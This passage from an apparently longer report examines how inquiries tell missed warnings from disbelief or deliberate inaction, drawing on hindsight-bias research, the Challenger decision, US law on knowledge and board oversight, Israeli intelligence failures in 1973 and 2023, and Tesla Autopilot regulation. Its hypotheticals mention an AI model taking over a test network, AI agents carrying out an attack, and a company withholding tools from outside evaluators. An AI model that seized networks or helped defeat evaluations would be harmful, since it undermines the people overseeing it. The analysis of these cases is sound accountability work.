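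Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success is *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), in which Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a fairly large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues repeated the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was only 0.12. Pinto reported the other failure in 2024, in work that also included a study of depressive symptoms, and described the result in almost the same words as Seda and colleagues. The two may come from one project, in which case they would count as a single failure.

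Evidence for hindsight bias comes from more than this one design. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's retrospective, finds the bias in many experimental and real-world settings, including medicine, the law and safety engineering. It also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, which is a problem for inquiries. Helping people reconstruct how things looked at the time might work better.

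An inquiry could limit hindsight by building a file that ends on the day of the decision. For the invented company, the file would contain everything the head of releases had received by 1 June and nothing from July, when the attack took place. Someone who had not heard about the attack would read it, estimate the danger and say what they would have done.

The file should include the other warnings that were competing for attention at the time. If the head of releases had 40 reports that month, and six of them called for a delay, the network report would have stood out less than it does when an inquiry reads it alone.

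The investigator should also look at what the same person did with similar reports. Suppose the head of releases had postponed a model in March because of a weaker network result. They evidently knew what such a result meant, so they probably didn't misunderstand the one in May, and the investigator should ask what had changed. If they had instead released six models after similar reports and nothing had gone wrong, they may have stopped believing the evaluation team.

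Another way to reduce hindsight bias is to explain how things could have turned out differently. In a 1988 experiment, Hal Arkes and colleagues told some physicians a patient's correct diagnosis, then asked them to give a reason for each possible diagnosis. This reduced their bias but did not remove it. Two or three alternatives seem to be enough. People who struggle to think of ten can take the difficulty as a sign that the real outcome was inevitable.

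People under investigation may make the opposite error, because those who had some control over a bad outcome tend to say they could never have seen it coming. Bystanders are more inclined to say they knew all along, so an inquiry that relies on interviews will collect both kinds of account.

### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against it. The record of that evening is unusually full, but people still disagree about what it shows.

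In July 1985, one of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, that a failure of the joint could cost lives. On 27 January, with freezing weather on the way, Thiokol held a conference call with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. The engineers, with Lund's support, recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F (12°C), the O-ring temperature on the coldest flight so far.

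Marshall's managers objected to the recommendation. George Hardy was "appalled" by it but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted to wait until April. Thiokol's staff then left the call to talk among themselves, and a senior manager, Jerald Mason, told Lund to stop thinking like an engineer and think like a manager. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision without the engineers. After about half an hour, Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching.

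The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, concluded that Thiokol's management changed its position at Marshall's urging and against its engineers' views to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the NASA officials who gave final approval never heard about the objection and would probably not have launched if they had. On this reading, Thiokol's managers chose to disregard a warning that NASA's top officials missed.

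Later in 1986, the science committee of the House of Representatives instead found that managers at every level had received information about the faulty joint, and it blamed years of poor technical decisions more than poor communication. The two inquiries are partly about different warnings, so they conflict less than they seem to. Earlier reports of O-ring damage reached top managers, but the engineers' objection on 27 January did not.

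#### Were the charts to blame?

Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that the engineers presented their case badly. They faxed NASA 13 charts, none of which plotted O-ring damage against temperature for all the flights. Much of the discussion focused on two flights, one at 53°F and one at 75°F. Gas had leaked past an O-ring on both, so Marshall's managers could say that temperature made no clear difference.

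The charts used in the Challenger launch decision left out the flights without O-ring damage. Including them would have made the pattern much clearer. The Rogers Commission counted O-ring damage on all 4 flights at 63°F or below, but on only 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above. Tufte believed nobody would have dared to launch after seeing a proper graph.

Boisjoly and three co-authors replied in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002) that the engineers did not have all the temperature data Tufte's graph required, and that the graph mixes air temperatures with O-ring temperatures. The engineers mainly worried that cold rubber springs back too slowly to seal the joint, which a graph of past damage would not have shown directly.

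The reply seems right on the point that matters most for attribution. The managers did not need a graph to understand a recommendation not to launch below 53°F. Better charts might have convinced them, but they had already received and understood the warning.

Tufte's confidence also comes partly from hindsight. *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) used data from the earlier flights to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F. That risk was far too high when NASA could have waited for warmer weather, but even a perfect analysis would not have made disaster look certain.

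#### Risk accepted in small steps

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the decision back to the first shuttle flights. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings. When it damaged one on the second flight, in 1981, engineers measured the damage, calculated that the ring could survive worse, and accepted the risk. After later flights, they judged new damage against the damage they had already accepted rather than against the original design. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance.

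On this account, Marshall's managers had followed NASA's procedures each time, often relying on analyses by the same engineers who now objected. They saw the objection as a weak argument against a settled judgement. If this is right, they launched because they had gradually come to disbelieve the danger over five years, and they were not gambling with the crew's lives.

Vaughan's critics think this excuses the managers too easily. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who also studied accidents, argued in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan had substituted culture for power as the explanation. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had refused to sign the recommendation to launch, and his book *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009) also stresses the pressure that managers applied.

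One part of the record supports the critics. In 1985 Mulloy placed a formal constraint on launches because of O-ring damage, then waived it before each later flight. People who no longer notice a danger don't usually restrict launches because of it. Vaughan would answer that waivers had become routine at NASA, so signing one didn't feel like accepting a new risk.

The question is easier to settle for individuals than for NASA as a whole. The objection never reached the officials who gave final approval, so the claim that they chose inaction fails the hoop test. The claim passes for Marshall's managers, who heard the objection, but their complaints about the data fit disbelief at least as well. The strongest evidence of choice concerns Lund, who supported the engineers, saw no new data during the break and then changed sides after being urged to think like a manager. This is not quite a smoking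 gun, because Lund told the commission that the group had ended up trying to prove that the launch would fail, and could not. He may have begun to doubt the warning, perhaps sincerely, when the customer demanded proof.

Vaughan's account also affects which decisions an inquiry should examine. Suppose an AI company releases three models in succession, and they take over the test network in two, three and then four tries out of ten. Each result is only slightly worse than the last, so no single release looks reckless. The investigator should compare each result with the limit the company originally set and find out who agreed to each departure from it.

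### What the law counts as knowing

Courts often have to decide what someone knew. In Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court distinguished three degrees of awareness. A negligent person should have known about a substantial and unjustified risk but did not. A reckless person knew about such a risk. A wilfully blind person believed that a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it, and the law can treat that person as if they knew it.

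These categories only roughly match the ones an investigator needs, negligence and recklessness. A missed warning is negligent only if a reasonable person would have caught it, and a deliberate non-response is reckless only if the risk was unjustified. A head of releases who had good reason to think an attack was too unlikely to justify a delay might be neither negligent nor reckless. Disbelief has no category of its own, and will usually count as negligence if it was sincere but unreasonable.

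In this case, Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, wanted to supply deep fryers to an American company. It bought a fryer made by the French firm SEB and copied everything except the cosmetic features. Because SEB had made that fryer for a foreign market, it carried no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, but didn't mention that the design was copied. The lawyer failed to find SEB's patent and gave a favourable opinion.

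A lower court had held Pentalpha liable because it deliberately disregarded a known risk that SEB had a patent. The Supreme Court rejected that test because it required only a known risk, rather than a belief that a patent was highly probable, and only indifference to that risk, rather than an active effort to avoid finding out. Pentalpha still lost, largely because of what it had kept from its lawyer. Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that the court should not have accepted it as a substitute.

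Under this test, the invented company's decision in February to drop the network test was probably not wilful blindness, because nobody strongly suspected what the test would find. It would be different if an engineer had said that the model would almost certainly take over the network, and the head of releases had cancelled the test so that nobody could put the result in writing. A company could also copy Pentalpha's treatment of its lawyer by hiring outside evaluators and withholding from them the tools that had made the model dangerous in the company's own trials.

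#### Directors and red flags

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has separate rules for directors. They go back to the 1996 Caremark case, which concerned a healthcare company that had paid heavy penalties over illegal payments to doctors. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to the board, or if they had such a system but consciously ignored its warnings, or "red flags". In either situation, the shareholders have to show bad faith, not just carelessness. The Caremark court called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

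Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) shows that shareholders can survive a motion to dismiss when they allege that a board failed to monitor a serious risk. Three people died in 2015 after a listeria outbreak linked to ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries. Shareholders alleged that managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but that the board had no food safety committee and no rule requiring managers to pass such reports on. A lower court dismissed the suit, and the Delaware Supreme Court revived it.

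The shareholders did not need to show that the directors knew about the listeria. Because the company made only ice cream, food safety was so important that the lack of a board-level system to monitor it could support a finding of bad faith. The court was deciding only whether the allegations, if true, were enough for the case to continue.

An AI company's board that never arranged to hear about evaluations of dangerous capabilities might face a similar claim, but Delaware courts have mostly applied these duties to breaches of the law. In a 2009 case about Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages, the Court of Chancery would not hold directors liable merely for failing to foresee a business risk. If releasing a dangerous model breaks no law, shareholders may find it hard to win.

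#### How the law can reward not looking

Negligence is easier to prove than deliberate inaction because the plaintiff doesn't have to show what anyone knew. California's suit against OpenAI over an attack by the company's AI agents, for example, alleges that the attack was foreseeable. An investigator therefore could not tell from a finding of negligence whether a company missed a warning or chose not to act on it.

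Negligence is also the test most exposed to hindsight bias. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people to judge whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood. Three quarters of those judging in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. Most people who learned that the flood had happened found the city negligent for not taking the precautions.

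Skipping a test can count as negligence if a reasonable company would have run it. But the law gives companies some reason to avoid testing. If the invented company runs the network test, gets a bad result and releases the model anyway, the report is evidence that it knew the risk, and a court might call the release reckless. If it drops the test to save time, a plaintiff may be able to prove only negligence, which often leads to lower damages. The doctrine of wilful blindness removes this advantage only when someone already strongly suspected the result. A legal duty to run the test would reduce the advantage further, because a plaintiff could then point to the missing test without proving why the company skipped it.

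## The surprise attacks on Israel in 1973 and 2023

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on two fronts during Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. More than 2,600 Israelis died in the war. On 7 October 2023, fighters from Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, broke through the border fence, killed more than a thousand people and took about 250 hostages.

Both attacks surprised Israel's leaders, although their own intelligence officers had collected good evidence of what was coming. Most of the record points to disbelief. In 1973, however, the head of military intelligence also came closer to choosing not to look, because he left switched off the listening devices that might have shown whether an attack was coming.

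### What Israel knew in 1973

About 80% of Israel's soldiers were reservists, and the army needed about two days to call them up. Commanders relied on military intelligence, the only body that assessed intelligence for the government, to give them that much notice. Brookings' *Enigma*, a history of the 1973 intelligence failure, recounts that in 1972 military intelligence promised in writing that five or six days' warning was almost certain.

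Before the 1973 war, Israeli intelligence analysts worked from a doctrine that Israelis later called "the conception". They believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had the air power to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Much of this came from one excellent spy, Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Egypt's late president Nasser. Marwan told the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that President Sadat wanted long-range bombers and Scud missiles first. The analysts kept the doctrine even though Marwan reported after April 1973 that Sadat was changing his mind and now thought anti-aircraft missiles would give enough cover for a short advance across the Suez Canal.

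The false alarm of May 1973 began in April with a warning from Marwan. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, and Aryeh Shalev, the head of research, did not believe it. The army called up some reservists anyway. Egypt's exercise ended without an attack, which made Zeira and Shalev more confident in their judgment, but Egypt left much of its artillery and bridging equipment near the canal.

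The table lists the main warnings that autumn, using the dates in Brookings and in Gross (2020), in *Declassified*. "Declined" means a deliberate non-response.

| 1973 | Warning | Who received it | Response | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 September | King Hussein of Jordan says Syria's army is in position to attack and Egypt would probably join | Prime Minister Golda Meir, then Defence Minister Moshe Dayan and the intelligence chiefs | The chiefs find it vague; Dayan thinks the king is exaggerating but sends some tanks to the Golan Heights | Disbelieved, with a partial response |
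| 30 September | The CIA passes on Hussein's report that five Syrian divisions are ready | Israeli intelligence | Tells the CIA not to worry | Disbelieved |
| 3 October | Photographs show 850 Syrian tanks near the front, up from 250 six months earlier | Meir and a few senior colleagues | Shalev calls it posturing, and Meir thanks him for calming her | Disbelieved |
| 4–5 October | The Soviet Union flies its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria | Zeira, Dayan and the army command | More tanks go to the Golan, but the estimate stays at "low probability" | Disbelieved, with growing doubt |
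| 5 October, 4.45 pm | A secret message explains the evacuation: Egypt and Syria intend to go to war | Military intelligence | Someone holds it back overnight | Missed by ministers; unclear for Zeira |
| 6 October, about 4 am | Marwan reports that war will begin that day | Zeira, Dayan and the army command, then Meir | Meir mobilises the reserves but rejects a first strike | Believed; first strike declined |

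Meir's refusal to strike first is the clearest example of deliberate inaction in the crisis. She believed the warning and knew that Elazar, the chief of staff, wanted to attack first. She later told her cabinet that Israel would have risked getting no American aid if it had started the war. Her decision was reasoned, and it would be odd to count it as a failure.

The overnight delay on 5 October is harder to classify. According to Gross, an officer recalled being told that Zeira had ordered staff to hold the message. Zeira wrote to investigators that he did not remember doing so. He suggested that the message might have seemed to add nothing new, and that he might have been hoping for better ones. That explanation would make the delay a case of disbelief, but Zeira was defending his career and trying to reconstruct his own reasons.

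Ministers also did not learn that the analysts disagreed. Zusia Keniezer, who ran the Jordan desk, told Shalev that Hussein's message meant war, and Shalev called him an alarmist. By 5 October, five of the six senior analysts who covered Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, but the estimate that ministers received rated the probability "low" in its fortieth paragraph. The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures* reports Dayan's testimony that he never heard an estimate that disputed Zeira's.

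Ephraim Lapid, then a deputy department head in military intelligence, recalls in Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* that nobody raised a hand when Shalev asked in meetings whether anyone disagreed. His account differs from the usual explanation, which is Zeira's forceful manner. The Mossad also withheld information from Meir. According to Israel National News, its chief, Zvi Zamir, told investigators that it did not want to give her an incomplete report while people were still debating whether Egypt was preparing for war or an exercise.

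The Egyptians were also surprised that Israel had not responded to their preparations, according to Marwan's last report, held in the Israel State Archives. They thought that either the Israelis were watching calmly and were ready to destroy the Egyptian army, or the Israelis did not understand what was going on.

### The Agranat Commission

Meir wanted to choose when an investigation would take place, and early in the war she promised that "heads would not roll". Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir's Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974* describes how public pressure forced an investigation. On 18 November 1973 the cabinet asked Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court, to set up a commission. Its mandate covered the intelligence that arrived in the days before the war, the decisions military and civilian bodies made about it, and the fighting up to the point where the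 army contained the attack. Besides Agranat, the members were another Supreme Court justice, the state comptroller and two former chiefs of staff.

In its partial report of 1 April 1974, the Agranat Commission (1974) put most of the blame on military intelligence and gave three reasons for its failure. The analysts had clung to the conception after it was obsolete. Zeira had promised the army enough warning to call up its reserves, though he had no grounds for such an absolute promise. In the last days before the war, his staff had explained away many warnings as signs of an Egyptian exercise and a Syrian defensive deployment. The failure the commission described is an example of what this report calls disbelief.

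The commission recommended removing Zeira, Shalev and Elazar. It thought Elazar should have asked for a partial mobilisation at the start of the week and an extensive one by the morning of 5 October, even without knowing the enemy's intentions. It cleared Dayan because it judged that a reasonable defence minister did not have to order more precautions than the general staff recommended. It praised Meir for mobilising on the last morning.

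Zeira accepted some responsibility for error but disputed the main charge. He wrote that he had promised to warn of preparations for war, and that judging Sadat's intentions was the government's job. This is not very convincing, because his department had been telling ministers how probable a war was, which it could hardly do without judging intentions.

Elazar resigned and made a better complaint to the cabinet, that the commission had not judged him and Dayan by the same criteria. Yitzhak Rabin, a minister and former chief of staff, asked whether the government could send the report back, since the report had avoided the question of the government's own responsibility. Newspapers made similar objections. JTA's *Nation Stunned by Agranat Committee Report Many See Elazar as Scapegoat* quotes one newspaper's charge of "obvious discrimination" between the two men.

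The commission treated Elazar and Dayan differently because recommending mobilisation was Elazar's job and the law did not make the defence minister a "Super Chief of Staff". But if Elazar should have acted on the size of the enemy forces regardless of the intelligence estimate, it is hard to see why Dayan could safely rely on that estimate. Dayan had visited the Golan on 26 September and had been worried enough to send tanks.

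The cabinet's mandate to the commission covered civilian decisions, but the commission chose to judge ministers only on "direct responsibility" and to leave their responsibility to parliament to the politicians. Many people took this for an acquittal, and after protests Meir resigned on 10 April.

The mandate did restrict the commission in another way, by starting with "the days preceding" the war. In an interview with Israel Hayom, the historian Yigal Kipnis puts most of the blame on policy earlier in 1973. He argues that Dayan and Meir expected Sadat to wait for a secret diplomatic process and did not want a crisis just before an election. If so, their disbelief was partly convenient. An inquiry into a week of intelligence reports was unlikely to examine this closely. The BESA Center's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020) adds that people who describe the failure as a lack of warning can easily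 claim to have fixed it.

Yigael Yadin, a member of the Agranat Commission, had proposed about a decade earlier that the Mossad and the foreign ministry build up their own research staffs, but nobody had acted on the proposal. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* says the commission gave him an opening to try again. The commission recommended ending military intelligence's monopoly on assessment. This was sensible, but Yadin had the idea before he heard any evidence about 1973.

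### The devices that stayed off

Israel's leaders also felt safe because of secret listening devices that Israel had planted on the Egyptian side of the canal. Officials called them the "special means of collection" or the country's "insurance policy". The journalist Howard Blum, quoted in Israel Hayom, says the devices tapped telephone and cable lines outside Cairo and could pick up conversations in the rooms around the telephones. In May 1973 they had helped Israel determine that Egypt's manoeuvres were only an exercise.

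Using the devices was risky because their batteries did not last long, commandos would have had to replace the batteries, and an Egyptian search might have found the devices. After Egypt apparently discovered some other Israeli equipment that summer, military intelligence switched the devices on only for short tests every few weeks, and only Zeira could order any further use.

Menachem Digli, the head of collection, testified that from Sunday 30 September to Thursday 4 October he asked Zeira two or three times a day to switch on the special devices. Zeira refused each time. Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war, documents show* reports that Dayan learned this only from Digli's testimony. Dayan told the commission he had been certain the devices were on, and that he had been confident of getting a warning largely because of them. Elazar also testified that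 he did not know. The minister Israel Galili replied, "I am shocked, not surprised," when Yadin asked whether the news surprised him.

Zeira said that he would switch the devices on only when he was uncertain, and that for most of the week he had no doubt he was watching an exercise, so he could not justify the risk. He said the decision was his and that he did not like handing his responsibilities to his superiors. He also said that the devices picked up nothing useful when he did use them. In 2013 he told Israel Hayom that he had a document from the devices' operator showing that they ran for more than nine hours, from Thursday night until 11 am on Friday.

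Yossi Langotsky, who commanded the unit in charge of the devices, says this was only a technical check, due to finish by 6 am. Kipnis sides with Zeira on this point. Kipnis has seen a telegram from Friday afternoon that lists the lines the operator monitored and the few insignificant things he heard. Zeira adds that a technical check takes 15 minutes.

This argument matters for one famous exchange. On Friday morning Dayan asked whether there was anything unusual in the chatter on the Egyptian lines, and Zeira answered, "Totally quiet." That was true if the devices had been listening all night, but misleading if they had only been checked. (Zeira told the commission that he was not referring to the devices.) The argument has little bearing on the days before, because both sides accept that the devices were off on 3 October, when Meir and her colleagues met and decided that they need not worry.

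Zeira testified that he had been uncertain twice, on 30 September–1 October and on 4–5 October. By his own rule about uncertainty, he should have switched on the devices the first time, which is when Digli says he began refusing to.

Nobody knows whether using the devices earlier would have changed anything. Uri Naaman, then a young intelligence officer, says that once they were fully on, just before the attack, they confirmed that Egypt was preparing for war. Zeira says they gave no sign until the war began. Noam Shapira, who ran electronic intelligence collection on Egypt, thinks they would have added nothing. Kipnis points out that the Egyptians passed the final order in paper envelopes. Israel's interrogations of about 4,000 captured soldiers fit this, since 95% had learned of the war only that morning. Gilboa, in *Crucial Warning Goes Unheeded*, says the episode offers no particular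 lesson for intelligence.

The 1973 case is relevant to attribution. Dayan and Elazar took the devices' silence as evidence of peace, but nobody had turned the devices on.

### Was it deliberate?

*Conscious Action and Intelligence Failure* (Levy and Bar-Joseph, 2009) argues that post-mortems overlook deliberate acts because they tend to explain failures by honest error. The Agranat Commission's treatment of Zeira seems to bear this out. The commission criticised him for "exaggerated caution" in not using additional measures available to him, which must include the devices, and attributed his repeated refusal to a mistaken belief, his faith in the conception. Secrecy may be part of the reason. The devices were classified, and according to IDF Archives' *Agranat Committee*, only the introduction to the final report of more than 1,500 pages became public at the time.

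Zeira did three separate things, or may have done, and the evidence for them differs.

He deliberately kept the devices off, but he seems to have done so because he was sure there would be no war. Nothing in his testimony or Digli's suggests that he thought an attack highly probable, so this was probably not wilful blindness in the American legal sense.

Zeira also knowingly left his superiors uninformed. He told the commission that he did not normally bring them matters within his own authority. This omission is the strongest support for Levy and Bar-Joseph because it does not depend on what he believed about Egypt. Elazar and Dayan were entitled to know the basis for his estimate, however sure he was of it.

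It is unproven whether Zeira actively deceived his superiors. Two of his subordinates, Digli and Yoel Ben Porat, recalled Elazar telling them after the war that he had asked Zeira directly whether he was using these sources and that Zeira had said yes. If their accounts are accurate, Zeira lied, but both are second-hand, and both men had pressed Zeira to use the devices. Bar-Joseph told Israel Hayom that Zeira knew what his superiors believed and made a "calculated" choice not to correct them. Yet in a 2013 article, which The Wilson Quarterly's *Why did Israel fail to anticipate the Yom Kippur War?* (2014) summarises, Bar-Joseph calls Zeira's reasons a mystery that will probably never be fully solved.

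In *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, Raz agrees that Zeira misled people but makes the more radical claim that Dayan knew the devices were off. On this view, Dayan wanted the Arabs to attack first so that Israel could stop them on a new defensive line, and Zeira was serving that policy. Dayan swore that he was surprised, but this counts only a little against the theory because the denial was self-serving. The bigger problem is that the theory requires Dayan to have expected an attack, and almost everything he did that week suggests that he did not.

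The evidence so far therefore supports Levy and Bar-Joseph's argument about what Zeira did, but not about why he did it. He deliberately withheld information, probably because he was honestly mistaken about Egypt. Investigators who look only for deliberate withholding or only for honest mistakes will miss part of the explanation.

### The warnings before 7 October 2023

After 1973, military intelligence set up a unit to argue against its own mainstream view. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) reports that by October 2023 the unit had fewer officers and a lower-ranking commander, and had lost its relevance. Meanwhile, most officials had come to believe that Hamas wanted to govern Gaza and improve its economy, and would not risk a war.

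Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, had Hamas's attack plan, which it nicknamed "Walls of Jericho". The plan described assaults on border posts and civilian communities. *Israel's Intelligence Failure Prior to 7 October 2023* (Wagner, 2024) notes that the army had known since 2016 that Hamas was considering such an operation.

A non-commissioned officer in the unit, known as V., noticed that Hamas was rehearsing the plan. She sent three warnings over six months and concluded that it was a plan to start a war. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) recounts that shortly before the attack, she emailed the Gaza Division's intelligence chief and other senior officers. She wrote that Hamas had trained forces who could carry out the plan when ordered, and that it was "no longer a plan only on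 paper".

The army's border observers, young women who watched the Gaza fence through cameras, saw the rehearsals too. From early 2023 they reported drills with drones and paragliders, practice attacks on tanks and attempts to knock out cameras. Hamas did not try to hide anything, according to one observer, whereas Egypt had hidden its plans in 1973 even from its own soldiers.

A third warning was a Unit 8200 report called "Detailed End-to-End Raid Training". *Israeli Intelligence Misses Again* (Harding, 2024) says the report described fighters storming a mock army outpost and planning to take 200 to 250 hostages. In the 2023 attack, the attackers took 251 hostages.

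| 2023 warning | How far it got | Reason recorded for discounting it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Walls of Jericho" | The Gaza Division | An aspiration beyond Hamas's ability | Disbelieved |
| V.'s warnings | Senior intelligence officers | "It sounds imaginary to me," a lieutenant colonel replied | Disbelieved there; unclear higher up |
| Border observers' reports | Senior officers in the Gaza Division and military intelligence | The observers blame sexism, rank and poor organisation | Probably disbelieved |
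| Raid training report | Disputed | None recorded | Cannot be sorted |
| A Shin Bet informant who gave the date, two months ahead | The Shin Bet, the domestic security service | A new source whose reliability was not yet clear | Disbelieved |
| Egypt's warning of "something big" | Disputed | Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office denies receiving it | Cannot be sorted |
| Signs of an infiltration, the night before | Army and Shin Bet officials | They apparently expected a small raid | Scale disbelieved, with a small response |

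Junior staff in Unit 8200 and army sources give different accounts of what happened to the raid training report. The junior staff say they flagged it to senior officers, who ignored it. Army sources told the broadcaster Kan that the unit failed to draw clear conclusions and never sent the report to the highest-ranking officials. They also said that a junior officer in the Gaza Division found it on 1 October, saw its importance and discussed it only with even more junior people. Dated emails with named recipients would settle whether senior officers disbelieved the warning or missed it.

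Hanauer and Connell write that Netanyahu ignored foreign warnings, but Wagner records that Netanyahu's office denied it. Without a record of the conversation, an investigator cannot say whether Egypt delivered the warning.

The reasons for disbelief are also hard to reconcile. Hanauer and Connell find that leaders thought Hamas did not want a war. Harding finds that senior officers took the training as a sign of intent but not of ability. Someone who thought Hamas intended to attack but lacked the means had good reason to keep checking whether it had acquired them. Different officers may have held different views, or people may have been sure that no attack was coming and less careful about their reasons for thinking so.

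Government and military leaders have since objected that nobody warned them of an "imminent planned invasion". Harding calls that an impossibly high standard for a warning. The objection has some merit, because V.'s email described the method and the targets but gave no date. The informant reportedly gave a date, but to a different agency. Anyone who had seen both the email and the date would have had a tactical warning in Dahl's sense.

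Some earlier decisions made this less likely. Officials ranked Iran, the Lebanese group Hezbollah and violence in the West Bank above Hamas, and moved intelligence resources away from Gaza. Weeks before the attack, the army transferred three battalions from Gaza to the West Bank. New software in military intelligence put reports into a shared pool that analysts had to search, replacing the practice of sending assessments directly to senior officers. None of the people who made these decisions is known to have expected an attack.

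Hanauer and Connell blame leaders' "unwillingness to see the connections that analysts made for them", which suggests that the leaders chose not to believe the warnings. Nothing on record so far shows that any leader accepted that Hamas was about to invade and chose to do nothing. The lieutenant colonel's reply is fairly good evidence that the disbelief was real, since an officer who privately believed V. would have been unlikely to put in writing that her warning sounded imaginary.

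### Who investigated 2023

Much of the early evidence came from leaks. Wagner, writing in January 2024, thought the leaked material was genuine but that someone had selected it to keep attention on the army's failures and away from the government's. In its own post-mortem, Unit 8200 praised V. and included its criticism of her superiors in a broader account of structural problems. Hanauer and Connell, who work for an American research institute and were looking for lessons for US intelligence, had less reason to protect anyone in Israel. They found two leadership failures, one civilian and one military, but had no power to call witnesses.

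The army published its own inquiries in February 2025. They concluded that the army had misjudged Hamas's intentions for years and treated the attack plan as unrealistic, but they did not examine the government's decisions. That November, a panel of retired officers under Sami Turgeman, appointed by a new chief of staff, judged several of the inquiries inadequate.

Netanyahu had refused to create an independent national commission. Later in November 2025, his cabinet decided against a state commission, whose members the president of the Supreme Court would have appointed, and instead chose an inquiry whose mandate ministers would write. Meir's ministers also wrote the mandate in 1973, but they let a judge choose the investigators.

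## Tesla's driver assistance and US safety agencies since 2016

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and recommends changes, but cannot make anyone adopt them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, sets safety standards, investigates defects and can order recalls. From 2017, the NTSB warned both NHTSA and Tesla about Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. NHTSA answered in writing and gave reasons, which is rare in such cases.

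Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road constantly and take over when necessary. Engineers call this Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5.

### The Florida crash

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a truck turning across its path. The crash killed the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. The car did not brake, because Tesla had not designed it to recognise crossing traffic. During the 37 minutes of the trip that Brown used Autopilot, the car detected hands on the wheel for 25 seconds.

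NHTSA opened an investigation in June 2016 and closed it on 19 January 2017 without finding a defect. Its report, *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), states that Autopilot would work on any type of road and that long distractions like Brown's were "uncommon, but foreseeable". A footnote adds that foreseeable misuse can legally count as a defect. However, NHTSA thought Tesla had already dealt with the risk, partly through a software update that locked drivers out of Autopilot for the rest of a trip if they ignored its warnings.

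NHTSA also reported that the cars' crash rate fell by almost 40% after Tesla installed the automatic steering. This is weak evidence that Autopilot was safe, because the figure covers all miles driven after the installation, whether or not Autopilot was in use, and about two thirds of the cars had no earlier mileage to compare.

The NTSB took a different view of the design in September 2017. It blamed the crash on the truck driver's failure to give way and on Brown's inattention, but found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting Brown stop paying attention for long periods and use the system on a road the owner's manual advised against. It also found that a hand on the wheel is a poor indicator of whether a driver is watching the road.

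The NTSB asked six carmakers to limit their systems to the conditions they had designed them for, and to find better ways to detect inattentive drivers. It asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that carmakers had set these limits, and to require carmakers to report crashes and miles driven with the systems on. According to Fortune (2017), Tesla said it would evaluate the recommendations and would keep telling customers that Autopilot was not fully self-driving.

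### What NHTSA and Tesla answered

The NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM*, a letter from February 2021, quotes NHTSA's first reply. NHTSA said it had "no current plans" to develop the method and would use its enforcement powers if it found incidents in which a system "did not perform as designed". This did not address the warning, because Autopilot had performed as designed at Williston and the NTSB objected to the design.

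In March 2018 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver. In March 2019 another driver died in Delray Beach, Florida, in a crash much like the one at Williston. The NTSB attributed the Delray Beach crash partly to NHTSA's failure to act on the 2017 recommendation.

This charge seems too harsh on NHTSA, which had had only 18 months and usually takes far longer to make rules. For example, carmakers began fitting electronic stability control in the 1990s, and NHTSA's requirement for it took full effect in 2011. The charge is stronger against Tesla, because its cars could already detect what type of road they were on and the company regularly changed Autopilot through software updates.

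After the Mountain View crash, the NTSB repeated its request for a verification method and asked NHTSA to investigate whether Autopilot was defective. NHTSA refused both requests in June 2020 (NHTSA, 2020). It called the method "complex, resource-intensive, potentially impractical" and unlikely to change the technology. It said tests would have to cover road type, weather, light and traffic, that the systems differed greatly, and that carmakers could alter them overnight. By law, a safety standard also has to be objective and practicable. NHTSA wrote only that it had not determined that a defect investigation of Autopilot was warranted.

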